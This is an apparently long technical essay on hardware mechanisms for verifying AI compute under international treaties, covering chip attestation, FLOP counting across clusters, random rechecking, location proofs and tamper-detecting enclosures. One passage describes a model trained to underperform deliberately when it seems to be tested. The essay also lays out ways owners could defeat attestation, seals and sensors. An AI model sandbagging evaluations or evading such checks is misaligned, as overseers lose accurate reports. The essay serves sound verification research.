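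Data centres in 2026 also use accelerators with much higher memory bandwidth. *Architecture Essay*, an article on a personal website, gives 8 terabytes a second for the HBM of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Encrypting all that traffic would take 6 × 10^14 operations a second, or 30% of an H100's computing power. Blackwell chips are faster than the H100, so encryption would take less than 30% of their own computing power. The share would stay at 11% if their speed had risen by the same factor as their memory bandwidth, about 2.7.

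Petrie and Aarne want a NIC that can encrypt 800 or 1,600 gigabits a second, which would take only about 0.4% or 0.8% of an H100. This small overhead is a strong argument for using the NIC, and existing NICs already encrypt traffic as it passes through.

If the encryption engine is too slow, the interlock could authenticate only a sample of the data. The sender would attach a signature to every block, but only some signatures would be genuine, following a secret random schedule shared with the recipient. If one signature in 100 is genuine and the recipient checks only those, the work falls by a factor of 100. An attacker who alters one block has a 99% chance of escaping notice, but one who alters 500 has less than a 1% chance. This might be enough to protect a large training run from tampering, but it doesn't keep the data secret, and it would do little to protect a message in which a single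 changed block matters. Petrie and Aarne suggest always authenticating the most important blocks, such as those containing FLOP counts.

### Getting rivals to trust the processor

Neither side of a treaty will want to install a processor that the other side designed in secret, because it could contain a backdoor. Intel's Management Engine, built into many of the company's processors, has some of the right functions, but its code is closed and deliberately hard to read.

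The obvious remedy is to publish the design. Each side could search it for weaknesses, then scan randomly selected finished chips and compare their circuits with the published version. Detailed scans usually destroy the chip, so inspectors would have to rely on samples. If a saboteur had altered 1% of the chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. The inspectors would also have to recognise the alteration. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) found that some circuit elements with different functions look identical in such scans, and recommended that designers of critical chips avoid those elements.

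*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips, and neutral organisations to help carry them out. A guarantee processor would be among the critical chips, but it could be far smaller and simpler than an accelerator, which should make thorough checks more realistic.

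Designers could build on OpenTitan and Caliptra, which are open-source roots of trust. A root of trust is a small component that checks a device's firmware and protects its keys, and all the device's later security checks depend on it. Caliptra is for data-centre chips, and the company zeroRISC has worked on a secure boot for OpenTitan that could withstand quantum computers. As of 2026, these designs can help with secure boot, identity and key storage, but they are not built to encrypt traffic at 800 gigabits a second or to recheck an accelerator's work. Petrie and Aarne suggested building on OpenTitan or a similar project, and estimated that designing a suitable block would take 10 to 40 person-years.

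The two sides could also use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Anyone can audit the configuration, and the chip's regular structure may be easier to inspect. A saboteur at the factory would not know which part of the chip will later perform which function, especially if different devices implement the same logic with different configurations. But an FPGA is slower than a dedicated chip of similar size, so it may be better suited to checking rules than to encrypting all traffic.

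Alternatively, each device could have three processors from different manufacturers. All three would run the same instructions, and the device would act on the result that at least two agreed on. Suppose each processor has an independent 10% chance of containing a backdoor. The chance that at least two do is 2.8%, so voting makes a false statement much less likely. But the chance that at least one does is 27%, and one may be enough to leak secrets if all three can read the data. Petrie and Aarne also warn that a single compromised processor could be used for sabotage. Voting doesn't protect against a flaw in the software that all three run.

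Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid the need for a processor that both sides trust. They would place a device on the connection between the data centre and the outside world to hash the contents of all traffic. The verifier would receive only the hashes, but could later require the owner to submit the matching data to a separate secure facility for checking. Each side would rely on its own processors. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light, would give each side a copy of what the other's processors send, but no means of altering it. When the device needs a random number, each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two so that neither side can control the result. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that is also meant to remove the need for mutually trusted chips by controlling how information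 moves.

This is an attractive solution, but Cankaya and colleagues have not yet validated it empirically, and it works only if no other channel leads out of the building. They also point out that an owner could leak data by hiding it in small variations in a model's outputs, at about 0.1 bits per token (the word fragment a model produces at each step). In the worst case, 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days. The device also can't directly observe the work inside the data centre or disable an accelerator. It might be enough for a verification treaty with good physical monitoring, but enforcement would still need a processor that both sides trust, placed beside the accelerator.

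## Producing statements about a chip that others can check

Even when a guarantee processor's readings are accurate, someone who has never seen the device and doesn't trust its owner needs a way to check them. Nvidia's H100 accelerator already supports a simple version of this check. It can attest to its identity and firmware, and a guarantee processor would follow much the same steps. Nvidia has published only an outline of the procedure, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026) reconstructs it from patents, open-source drivers and experiments on an H100.

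### One attestation from start to finish

At the factory, Nvidia burns a unique secret, the device identity key, into fuses on the chip. It also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU. Further certificates link this one to Nvidia's root certificate, and the verifier keeps its own copy of the root so that a compromised driver can't supply a false one. The certificates prove that Nvidia made a chip with this key, but someone at the factory could have kept a copy of the key, and the certificates contain nothing about the chip's current state.

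When the chip starts, secure boot rejects any firmware that Nvidia hasn't signed. The chip also computes a hash of the firmware, called a measurement, and combines the hash with its fused secret to produce a second key pair, the attestation key. It uses the device identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. Modified firmware would produce a different attestation key, so the measurement ties later statements to the firmware that the chip loaded. The measurement doesn't show whether that firmware has a flaw, or whether an attacker took control of it after start-up.

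The verifier then requests a report. On the H100, the report contains 64 records, with hashes of components such as firmware and configuration settings, and the firmware and driver versions. The chip signs the report with its private attestation key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed these hashes, but it doesn't show when.

An owner could save a report from a day when the chip ran approved firmware and present it a year later. To prevent this, the verifier sends a new, unpredictable random number, called a challenge, which the chip has to include in the report before signing it. Its presence shows that the chip signed the report after the challenge was sent.

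The verifier still can't be sure which chip answered. An owner could connect the verifier to a modified chip, pass the challenge to an unmodified chip elsewhere and return that chip's answer. In a June 2026 conference talk, two Nvidia engineers listed relay and substitution attacks among the unsolved problems (Nertney and Gilson, 2026). A register of devices would help, because a verifier could challenge every listed chip at once, and an unmodified chip can't sign with another chip's key.

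Finally, the verifier checks with one Nvidia service that none of the certificates has been revoked, and compares the answer with hashes of approved firmware and drivers downloaded from another. If both checks pass, the verifier has good evidence that a genuine chip loaded approved firmware. But Nvidia supplies the certificates, the revocations and the approved hashes, so a verifier that doesn't trust Nvidia gains little. Parties to a treaty could publish their own lists of genuine devices, and Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia already supports checks against a local list, without an internet connection. The parties would also have to agree on which firmware to approve, which is difficult if only one of them can read the source code.

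Attestation depends on the private key staying inside the chip. Someone who extracts the key can use a laptop to sign a false report with approved hashes and the right random number, and the report will pass every check. Revoking the key helps only after someone discovers the theft. Because each chip has its own key, the thief can impersonate only one device, but that may be enough to join a cluster and read its data. Physical attacks published in 2025 undermined attestation on current server processors. The enclosure therefore has to protect the key even if the owner never intends to remove the guarantee processor.

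### What Nvidia's confidential computing covers

Nvidia built this system for customers who rent GPUs from a cloud company and don't want to trust that company with their data. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, an isolated and encrypted part of the server's ordinary processor. The GPU and the virtual machine encrypt the data that passes between them.

In Nvidia's threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, the attacker may control the server's operating system, tap the connection to the GPU, try to install other firmware and physically remove the GPU. The model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its internal connections or its HBM, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That may reassure a cloud customer, but a state can afford to destroy many chips while learning how to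 carry out such an attack.

The trust assumptions of confidential computing also do not fit treaty verification. Confidential computing protects the person running the workload from the machine's owner, but in treaty verification the developer running the workload is the one under suspicion, and often owns the machine as well.

The protection is fairly good within Nvidia's threat model. Gu and colleagues found that the GPU and its driver set up 44 keys for different kinds of traffic. The researchers also read all 4.2 million locations in the address space through which a server normally controls its GPU. With confidential computing switched on, 99.78% of these locations returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. Nvidia has not published what most of these control registers do.

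Gu and colleagues then traced six routes data takes between the processor and the GPU. Encryption protected the contents of most commands and bulk transfers they could inspect, but often not the information around them. An attacker could read and change the pointers that track the queue of commands, and so might repeat, reorder or drop some commands. The signals sent to the driver when the GPU has finished erasing memory were also unprotected. The route that carries customers' programs and data uses closed-source software, so they could only reason about how Nvidia probably protects it. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

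Gu and colleagues couldn't establish which of the GPU's internal processors produces the attestation report, because Nvidia named one in a talk and another in its patents. They argue that this makes no difference to security, since both are inside the trusted part of the chip. The answer matters more to a rival state, which would want to know exactly what it is trusting.

Their experiments used one GPU at a time. Later software can put several H100s in one confidential virtual machine, but it leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed. This is a serious gap for large training runs, which move much of their data over NVLink.

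Nvidia's next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is meant to close this gap. Nvidia claims on its product page that confidential computing now extends across the full rack. VentureBeat (2026) reports that the rack is the first to encrypt every connection among its 72 GPUs, 36 ordinary processors and NVLink switches, but cites no independent test. In a technical article, Nvidia also describes a control point in each compute tray that is based on its BlueField-4 network processor and works independently of the server's software. A guarantee processor would need to be independent of the owner as well as of the owner's software.

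Encrypting the connections protects against someone who taps a cable, but it doesn't protect a key from someone who opens the chip that holds it. Nertney and Gilson also say that attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as a single system is a challenge in its own right. Valid reports from 72 GPUs don't prove that the GPUs are in the same rack, or that nobody has connected another one.

Even a perfect attestation of the firmware would not show what the accelerator has been computing. The companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security have worked on software that fills part of this gap. Petrie and Aarne describe EQTY's approach, in which the processor's and GPU's hardware keys sign a record of the software loaded at the start, and a temporary key signs all the code and data loaded later. An auditor with the full logs can then check how the developer trained a model. This approach could be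 put to use quickly for domestic oversight, but the developer can run other work without the recording software, and the system would not detect it.

### From one device to a cluster

A statement about a large training run has to combine evidence from thousands of devices. To do this, Petrie and Aarne use an encrypted cluster, in which the interlocks exchange keys so that only approved devices can share data. The recipient can also check that the sender is approved.

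The processors can look up public keys in a local list, which keeps the map of connections private, or ask an outside authority. The authority then learns the layout of every cluster before work starts, and can limit how much data the devices exchange or for how long. This would be useful for a treaty, but it reveals a good deal about how a developer works and lets the authority refuse permission. Using an authority could also reduce the amount of slow public-key cryptography. If 100,000 devices all sent data to one another directly, there would be about 10 billion pairs of sender and recipient.

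AES-GCM encryption requires a number that the sender never uses twice with the same key. A single repeat could let an attacker work out the key, so a device that loses power in the middle of a job should generate a new session key rather than risk repeating a number.

An encrypted cluster limits which accelerators can work together, but it doesn't show how much work they did.

### Counting FLOP across devices

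A developer might lie when it declares how it uses its accelerators. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a data centre whose owner claims to use 80% of it for serving users and 20% for training, when all of it is working on one large training run. The record of connections could expose this lie, but it wouldn't expose a developer that runs several jobs one after another, calls them unrelated and feeds the results of each into the next.

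Petrie and Aarne therefore sketch a count that follows the data. For each output, it adds up all the computation that could have influenced it:

1. The owner switches each accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory, then switches it on again.
2. The interlock creates a new session identifier for itself and sets its FLOP count to zero.
3. When the accelerator sends data to another, its interlock attaches a log with a separate entry for every source whose work could have influenced the data.
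4. The receiving interlock copies any new entries into its own log. If it already has an entry for a source, it keeps the higher figure.

The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 FLOP and sends its result back to A.

| Event | Log at A | Log at B | With one running total per device |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computes | A: 2,000 | Empty | A has 2,000 |
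| B receives the data and computes | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | B has 3,000 |
| A receives B's result | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A adds 3,000 to its own 2,000 and gets 5,000 |

The correct total is 3,000 FLOP. With separate entries, A can identify the 2,000 in B's log as its own earlier work. If A performed another 500 FLOP, only A's entry would change, and the total would rise to 3,500.

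The log is small because each accelerator's entry needs only 16 bytes for the session identifier, 12 bytes for the count and one bit to mark the type of source. A million entries take up about 28 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne round to 30. Twelve bytes can hold a count of up to about 8 × 10^28, well above any limit under discussion.

Petrie and Aarne consider a 30-megabyte log insignificant beside the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. That is true for large transfers, but a device sending a one-megabyte message would have to attach a log thirty times as large. They suggest that intermediate devices could summarise groups of entries where necessary. Sending only changed entries would also help, though less in a busy cluster, where many entries change at once.

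If an accelerator sends a long stream of data, it may keep computing after the log has gone out, and the new work could influence the end of the stream. The interlock can add an allowance for this work to its own count in advance and stop the stream if the accelerator exceeds it. Incoming data waits until the stream ends. The error doesn't build up as data passes between devices, because each device keeps the highest figure for each source rather than adding them together.

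The method assumes that each interlock has a record of how much its own accelerator has computed, which an interlock can't measure directly. The method can also miss work that produced no message. If 100 accelerators each try to solve a problem and only the one that succeeds sends its solution to be used as training data, the log would include that accelerator's work but not that of the other 99. Petrie and Aarne mention failed attempts at generating reasoning examples as a possible exception to their count. This exception could be large for a developer that trains on carefully selected outputs.

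### Data from outside

The count also fails if the developer can take a partly trained model out of the cluster and bring it back as ordinary data, because every interlock would then start counting again from zero. Petrie and Aarne propose two defences. Both begin by hashing data as it enters the cluster and logging the hash and the amount of data.

In the first, an auditor inspects the data, perhaps tracing the sources of a random sample, and signs a statement that people produced it. The verifier can then check that the auditor's hash matches the one in the log. This gives the auditor access to the training data, which developers guard closely, and it doesn't suit a model trained on legitimate synthetic data.

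The second defence is a delay, meaning the device accepts outside data only if someone can prove that the data existed some time ago. This proof keeps the data private because it uses only a hash. An auditor could confirm when they received the hash, or the developer could record it on a public blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries nobody can easily change.

Suppose each run may use up to 10^26 FLOP and outside data must be three months old. A developer that wanted to reach 10^27 FLOP would need ten runs, each continuing from the last. Petrie and Aarne calculate that this would take at least 30 months, but the first run can start immediately, so there are only nine delays, totalling 27 months, plus the time the runs take. Either figure would be a serious obstacle for a company racing its competitors, though less so for a state willing to wait.

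A long delay would be a nuisance for honest developers, who often want to train on recent data. Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts of data in immediately and log them, so that they couldn't accumulate unnoticed. An allowance of 4 gigabytes would keep out the weights of a model with 405 billion parameters, such as the largest Llama 3, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. But it would still let in roughly a billion tokens of text written by an earlier model, which could be very valuable for training.

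A much shorter delay could stop a developer from secretly running two clusters as one. Accelerators in the same training run exchange data constantly, so Petrie and Aarne think even a few seconds' delay might slow the run enough to prevent this. The interlock could impose the delay itself by holding all outside data in a buffer.

### Declared work and random rechecking

Counting FLOP is unusually easy because one number per source is enough. The guarantee processor needs a much fuller record to support a claim about how a developer trained a model.

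The simplest method, which Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, is to save hashes of the accelerator's memory at random moments. The developer later shows an auditor the full snapshots, with the code and data that explain how one led to the next. This could work well if the developer is willing to reveal its methods. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the logs could also stay on the device, like those in an aircraft's flight recorder, unless an incident needs to be investigated.

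Software could instead try to recognise forbidden work from its power use, memory use and communication patterns, without help from the developer. But an owner who knows how the software works can keep changing a forbidden workload until it passes. Petrie and Aarne propose updating the software regularly and rerunning it on old logs. A covert adversary would then have to worry that a future version will uncover today's cheating, though an overt one would only need to get past the current version.

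For a long research project, they favour a declared compute graph. This is a list of the operations in a workload, such as multiplying two matrices or sending a block of data to another device, with links that show which results each operation uses. The developer can declare the whole graph in advance, or each operation as it happens. Declaring the graph in advance lets the processor reject forbidden work before it starts, but in many models the next operation depends on the data. In a mixture-of-experts model, for instance, each token passes through only some parts of the network, and the choice of parts depends on the token. The developer would have to declare such operations as they happen.

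Petrie and Aarne estimate that each accelerator would produce ten one-kilobyte descriptions a second. At that rate, one device can easily store its own part of the graph. But a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would produce a gigabyte every second, and a cluster of a million would produce 10 gigabytes, which is too much for one device to write to its drive. The guarantee processors would therefore have to split the analysis among themselves, perhaps each time the developer saves the model's weights.

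They also have to check that the declarations are true. If the guarantee processor trusts the accelerator, it can simply read the instructions. Otherwise it can redo a random selection of the operations and compare the results. With the suggested 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power, it could recheck 1/192 of the operations if it did nothing else. It would then have a 191/192 chance of missing any one false result. The chance of missing n of them is

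(191/192)^n.

The chance of catching an owner passes 95% once they have falsified 574 operations. At ten operations a second, one accelerator would perform that many in less than a minute, and a forbidden training run would take vastly more operations.

The calculation assumes that:

- the processor chooses each operation independently and with the same probability, and the owner can't predict its choices;
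- the accelerator commits to each result before it can find out whether the processor will check it;
- the processor reads the true inputs and outputs;
- a false result differs from the true one by more than the tolerance for rounding;
- the processor is as efficient at these operations as the accelerator, and spends none of its time on other tasks.

The third assumption is the most doubtful for a processor in the NIC, because an attacker might falsify the data the processor reads from memory. Petrie and Aarne list this as a question for further research. The last assumption may also be too generous, since accelerators have special circuits for multiplying matrices.

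The processor could save a lot of work by rechecking a few numbers from every result, instead of a few results in full. Computing one number in the product of two matrices takes only a small fraction of the work of computing the whole product. If the whole result were false, rechecking a single number would almost certainly reveal it. An owner who changed only a few numbers would be harder to catch, but probably could not hide a different training run that way.

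Rechecking confirms that the accelerator did the declared work, but not that it did nothing else. A developer might honestly declare a permitted job and run a forbidden one in the gaps between its operations. To rule this out, the secure processor would need evidence from power use or timing that the declared work accounts for everything the accelerator did.

This is still a research proposal. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 20 person-years to create the language for describing workloads and a system for checking them, and another four to translate existing accelerator programs into that language. They think this work would be the most important advance among the checking methods because it could protect privacy and still be hard to fool. That seems right, but a simple FLOP count could be ready much earlier and might be enough for a first treaty.

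### Where a chip is

A device can also help to prove its location. Petrie and colleagues propose checking how close a chip is to trusted landmarks, which could be servers at known addresses. The landmark sends a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long this takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on the distance:

distance ≤ round-trip time × signal speed / 2.

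Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. A cautious verifier would allow for radio links, in which signals travel at almost 300,000 kilometres a second, and put the limit at 1,500 kilometres.

The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables rarely run in a straight line, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the limit for fibre. A circle with a 1,000-kilometre radius around Singapore includes both Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta, so a 10-millisecond answer can't show that a chip is in Singapore. An answer within one millisecond would place the chip within 100 kilometres. Using several landmarks can narrow the area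 further, since the chip must lie inside all of their circles.

An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem closer. The test can therefore show that a chip is near a permitted place, but not that it is far from a forbidden one. Relaying the challenge to a distant chip doesn't help an owner cheat, because the relay takes time. A stolen key would help, because a computer beside the landmark could then answer while the chip is on another continent. The test also locates only the part that signs, so an owner who can separate the guarantee processor from the accelerator can move the accelerator and leave the processor behind to keep answering.

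### Claims that remain hard

A device could prove that a model with a certain hash received a certain score on a certain test, without revealing the model. Proving that the score reflects what the model can do is much harder. A developer could train the model to do badly on dangerous tasks whenever it seems to be taking a test, and the device would then sign an accurate statement of a misleading score. Petrie and colleagues call robust evaluation a very difficult open problem. They think a device might be able to verify that no such training took place, though this too would be very difficult without exposing private details. States would also have trouble listing every dangerous capability in advance.

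This problem is worse when the device enforces a rule. Petrie and colleagues describe a device that tests a model regularly during training and stops the training if the score is too high. The developer would have a strong reason to keep the score low, and training could continue as long as the score stayed low.

Reinforcement learning is hard to detect for a different reason. A model produces answers, the answers are scored, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Producing the answers involves the same operations as serving users, and adjusting the weights looks like other training. A developer could run the two stages on separate accelerators weeks apart and save only the best answers in between. A complete compute graph might still show that the training data came from the model itself, but somebody would have to write a check that recognises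 this pattern without mistaking ordinary work for it. Petrie and Aarne leave this to future research, along with checks on the length of a model's reasoning and on whether a developer ran its evaluations properly. They allow four person-years for basic checks and at least ten for exploring more sophisticated ones.

Claims about military systems may be the hardest to check. A guarantee processor in a drone could attest to the limits on the drone's behaviour, but the drone's owner could replace the chip once a war began. Petrie and colleagues consider it very difficult to build the chip in so that it cannot be replaced, and to prove this to a rival.

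## Building an enclosure that detects tampering

Banks and other institutions keep their most valuable secret keys in hardware security modules, small sealed computers that erase the keys if someone breaks in. These modules have been on the market for decades and are the closest existing product to a flexHEG enclosure.

### What security modules already achieve

FIPS 140, the US government's standard for these modules, has four levels. A Level 4 module must have a protective envelope on every side. It must have a very high probability of detecting any attempt to get through the envelope, and must then immediately erase any unencrypted keys. It must also protect the keys when the temperature or voltage leaves the normal range, because attackers can use extreme cold or sudden voltage changes to make a circuit misbehave.

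IBM (2023) describes one such module, the 4770, in a public security policy. The 4770 plugs into a server's PCIe slot, and a second card holds its batteries. It has a tamper controller with a sensor attached. The module has no maintenance role, so no user is authorized to open it for repair. A bank can replace a faulty module, but an AI developer with one bad part in a rack of 72 accelerators would much rather fix it.

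Petrie and Aarne counted four Level 4 devices on sale in April 2025, from IBM and Private Machines. Some of those ratings, and possibly all, have since expired, because validations under the older version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, became historical on 21 September 2026, according to SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives that expiry date for IBM's 4770 in *Certificate #4558* (2023). NIST's *Certificate #3932* shows that Private Machines' ENFORCER R1 was also validated under FIPS 140-2.

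Two possible replacements, Private Machines' ENFORCER R2 and the u.trust Anchor CSe from the German company Utimaco, were still waiting for validation under FIPS 140-3 in late August 2026. Both appear in sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), a copy of the official queue. US agencies can no longer buy a module as a validated product once its validation expires, but the expiry doesn't mean that anyone has found a weakness.

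Nobody has publicly broken the current IBM and Private Machines devices, though Petrie and Aarne consider it unclear how well the devices would withstand an attack by a state. In 2001, researchers at the University of Cambridge extracted a key from an older IBM module, the 4758, by exploiting a flaw in its software, leaving the enclosure intact. A flexHEG with flawed firmware could fail in the same way.

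Neither company has published much about how its enclosure works. Petrie and Aarne think this is because hardware security favours the attacker more than cryptography does, so manufacturers rely partly on secrecy. Secrecy is reasonable for a bank, which only has to trust its supplier, but it is a serious problem for a treaty, because each side is a potential attacker and will also want to examine the enclosure before relying on it. A published design would have to remain secure after a rival's engineers had studied it for years, and there is little public evidence that any current enclosure would.

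Accelerators also use far more power than security modules. A standard PCIe slot supplies at most 75 watts, while Nvidia's B200 accelerator can draw 1,200. The wall around a security module needs openings only for a few wires, but the wall around an accelerator also has to let out at least 16 times as much heat.

### Sensing a break-in

An enclosure can use several kinds of sensor. The response times in the table are rough estimates based on Petrie and Aarne's remark that active sensing takes about a millisecond, while generating a key from the wall might take seconds.

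| Method | What it detects | Response time | Battery needed if mains power fails | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductive mesh, measured by resistance | Cuts and short circuits in the wall | About a millisecond | Yes | A narrow tool may fit between the lines, and an attacker may bridge a line before cutting it |
| Conductive mesh, measured by capacitance | Damage to the wall, and objects very close to it | About a millisecond | Yes | Readings drift with temperature |
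| Radio | Openings, and objects anywhere inside | About a millisecond | Yes | Moving parts may disturb it, and tests have used only metal probes |
| Sensors for light, temperature, radiation and voltage | One type of attack each | Milliseconds, longer for temperature | Yes | An attacker may find a method that none of them covers |
| PUF built into the wall | Damage to the wall, even with the power off | Seconds, at start-up | No | Too slow to stop an attack on a running device |
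| Seals and cameras | Signs that someone opened the enclosure | At the next inspection, or sooner if someone watches the cameras | No for seals, yes for cameras | Skilled attackers can open some seals without leaving obvious marks |

A mesh is a long, thin conductor that runs back and forth through the wall. Cutting it sharply raises its electrical resistance, and touching two lines together lowers the resistance. An attacker can try to avoid these changes by exposing a line, connecting a wire around the spot to be drilled, and then drilling. To make this harder, designers can have the circuit measure capacitance, which is the charge that neighbouring conductors store at a given voltage. Capacitance changes when someone removes material or brings a metal tool close, so the circuit may detect an attack before anything breaks.

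Radio sensing monitors the space inside the walls. A transmitter sends signals around a metal box, and a receiver records how they reflect off the contents. A new hole or tool changes the reflections. This could suit a server that already has a metal case, because nobody has to wrap it in mesh. However, Petrie and Aarne point out that the prototype they cite had been tested only with metallic probes. Metal reflects radio waves strongly, so those tests are weak evidence that the sensor would detect a thin glass or plastic tool. Fans and flowing coolant also change the reflections, and the sensor would have to distinguish those changes from tampering.

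The remaining sensors cover particular attacks. A light sensor can detect that someone has opened the case or aimed a laser at a chip. A temperature sensor helps against an attacker who chills the memory to make it keep its contents longer after the power goes off. A radiation sensor can detect X-rays that an attacker uses to look inside, and a voltage sensor can detect the brief disturbances that make a processor skip a security check. Petrie and Aarne suggest distributing sensors around the enclosure and letting each one trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't prevent the response by disabling a single controller.

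Independent triggers also cause more false alarms, which matter much more for accelerators than for bank modules because accelerators are so numerous and expensive. Suppose 100,000 devices each take 1,000 readings a second, or about 3 × 10^15 readings a year in total. If the noise follows a normal distribution, an alarm threshold of seven standard deviations would produce about 8,000 false alarms a year. If each one destroyed a $30,000 accelerator, the annual cost would be $240 million. A threshold of eight standard deviations would reduce the false alarms to about four a year, but it would also let an attacker disturb the sensor slightly more.

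The designer could instead require two consecutive readings above six standard deviations. With independent noise, 100,000 devices would then produce one false alarm in about 80 years, and each response would start only a millisecond later. But the noise won't be independent, because when an accelerator goes from idle to full power, the wall warms up and thousands of consecutive readings shift in the same direction. A sensor therefore also has to measure the temperature and correct for it. Petrie and Aarne list rare false alarms among their requirements but set no figure. A laboratory test of a few devices could not confirm a rate as low as a few alarms a year among 100,000 devices.

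### Turning the wall into a key

All the active sensors stop working without power. The traditional solution is a battery, which has to last through storage, shipping and the device's whole life. If it runs flat, the module has to treat its keys as lost, because it can't distinguish a neglected battery from an attack. Obermaier and Immler's 2018 history of enclosures, which Petrie and Aarne cite, describes a move away from battery-backed monitoring towards physically unclonable functions (PUFs). A PUF is a circuit or structure whose random manufacturing variations yield a secret key.

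In an enclosure PUF, the key comes from the enclosure wall. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) describes a foil with two layers of electrodes between two layers of shielding. Tiny manufacturing differences give each foil its own pattern of capacitances. When the device starts, it measures the pattern, computes a key from it and uses that key to decrypt its other keys. The device doesn't store the computed key while it is off. If someone drills through the foil while the device is in storage, the pattern changes, and the device can't recover its keys when it next starts.

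The pattern also changes with temperature and ordinary measurement noise, so the device needs an error-correcting code to recover the same key each time. The code can also help an attacker. Suppose the foil yields 200 bits, the code can correct up to 12 wrong ones, and a drill hole destroys 40. That is more than the code can correct alone, but an attacker who has measured the other 160 bits can guess the missing ones at random. About one guess in 120 will get at least 28 of the 40 right, and the code will correct the rest. A computer could make that many guesses almost instantly.

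If the hole destroyed 120 bits, the chance of success would drop to about one in 10^20. The designer therefore wants a mesh fine and interwoven enough that even a small hole changes much of the pattern, and a code that corrects no more errors than normal operation requires. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls for modelling environmental changes and tampering separately for this reason. The compromise is harder for an accelerator than for a bank module because the accelerator's enclosure is exposed to larger temperature swings.

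An enclosure PUF offers no protection once the device has computed its key and is running. An attacker who gets in quickly could read the key from working memory before the enclosure is measured again. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests actively monitoring the same wall after start-up, and the foil design includes faster sensing for this purpose. The active sensor detects an intrusion while the power is on, and if the attacker cuts the power first, the working memory loses its contents and the PUF protects the stored keys.

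An attacker might also read the key without damaging the foil. While the device computes the key, the secret travels along wires and sits briefly in the processor's registers. Petrie and Aarne warn that someone might read it there with a microscopic probe or a laser. A PUF that can generate many keys would avoid repeating the same measurement, but the device still needs one particular key to decrypt its stored data. Petrie and Aarne suggest placing these wires and registers where no tool can reach them without first destroying the PUF. This seems the better defence, although it is hard to be sure which places a laser can't reach from a distance.

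An enclosure PUF with active sensing seems the most attractive design for a guarantee processor that only signs statements. It needs no battery, and to succeed, an attacker has to preserve a fragile pattern without knowing it in advance. It is less suitable for enforcement, which also requires disabling the accelerator.

### Seals and cameras

A verification agreement may be able to use much simpler equipment. Nuclear inspectors put seals on containers and leave cameras running, then return to check whether anyone has opened a container. Petrie and Aarne think these methods would be fairly easy to adapt to accelerators, partly because data centres typically already have cameras. They estimate the work would take 2 to 10 person-years, and aim for a design that could be deployed within one to three years.

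The nuclear record is only partly reassuring. Petrie and Aarne cite research by Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco on the effectiveness of seals, and note that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War designs. They argue that it would still be difficult to do this to a large share of a data centre's accelerators without being noticed.

Suppose opening and resealing a device leaves a recognisable mark 2% of the time. An attacker who opens 150 devices has a 95% chance of leaving at least one mark. But if inspectors examine only a tenth of the devices, chosen at random, their chance of finding a mark is 26%. The attacker would have to open about 1,500 devices before the chance of discovery reached 95%.

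A forbidden training run on tens of thousands of accelerators would therefore be very risky, even with mediocre seals. But a thief who wants the weights from one device would face only a 2% chance of leaving a mark. The calculation assumes that the attacker makes occasional random mistakes. A laboratory that has learned to open a seal without leaving a mark can repeat the method on every device, so inspectors should use several kinds of seal and change them from time to time.

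Cameras can compensate for some of this, since an attacker would have to hide the tampering itself as well as its traces. But the owner controls the building and could replace the video with an old recording or block the view during a supposed repair. Inspectors would need cameras that sign their own footage, with seals on the cameras themselves.

### How much to put inside

The boundary could surround a chip, a board, a tray, a rack or a whole building. Its position determines what an attacker has to defeat, which data must be encrypted and how often someone will need to access the inside.

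An enclosure around a single chip leaves an attacker very little room to work. Tampering with the logic would probably require a focused ion beam, an expensive laboratory machine that can cut and rebuild individual connections. The enclosure can also be added early in the supply chain, before anyone can modify the chip. But data that leaves the chip is outside the enclosure and should ideally be encrypted. Petrie and Aarne recommend a larger enclosure around the smaller one, to make it harder for an attacker to get the tools into position.

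Boards and trays are easier for an outside team to enclose because the team doesn't have to fit anything into the chip's package, and an enclosure the size of a standard tray could go into existing racks. A tray also contains the NICs, so a guarantee processor placed there would share an enclosure with the four accelerators it monitors. But the NVLink cables to the rest of the rack still cross the enclosure's boundary. On systems that leave this traffic unencrypted, an attacker could tap the connection or attach another accelerator without opening the tray.

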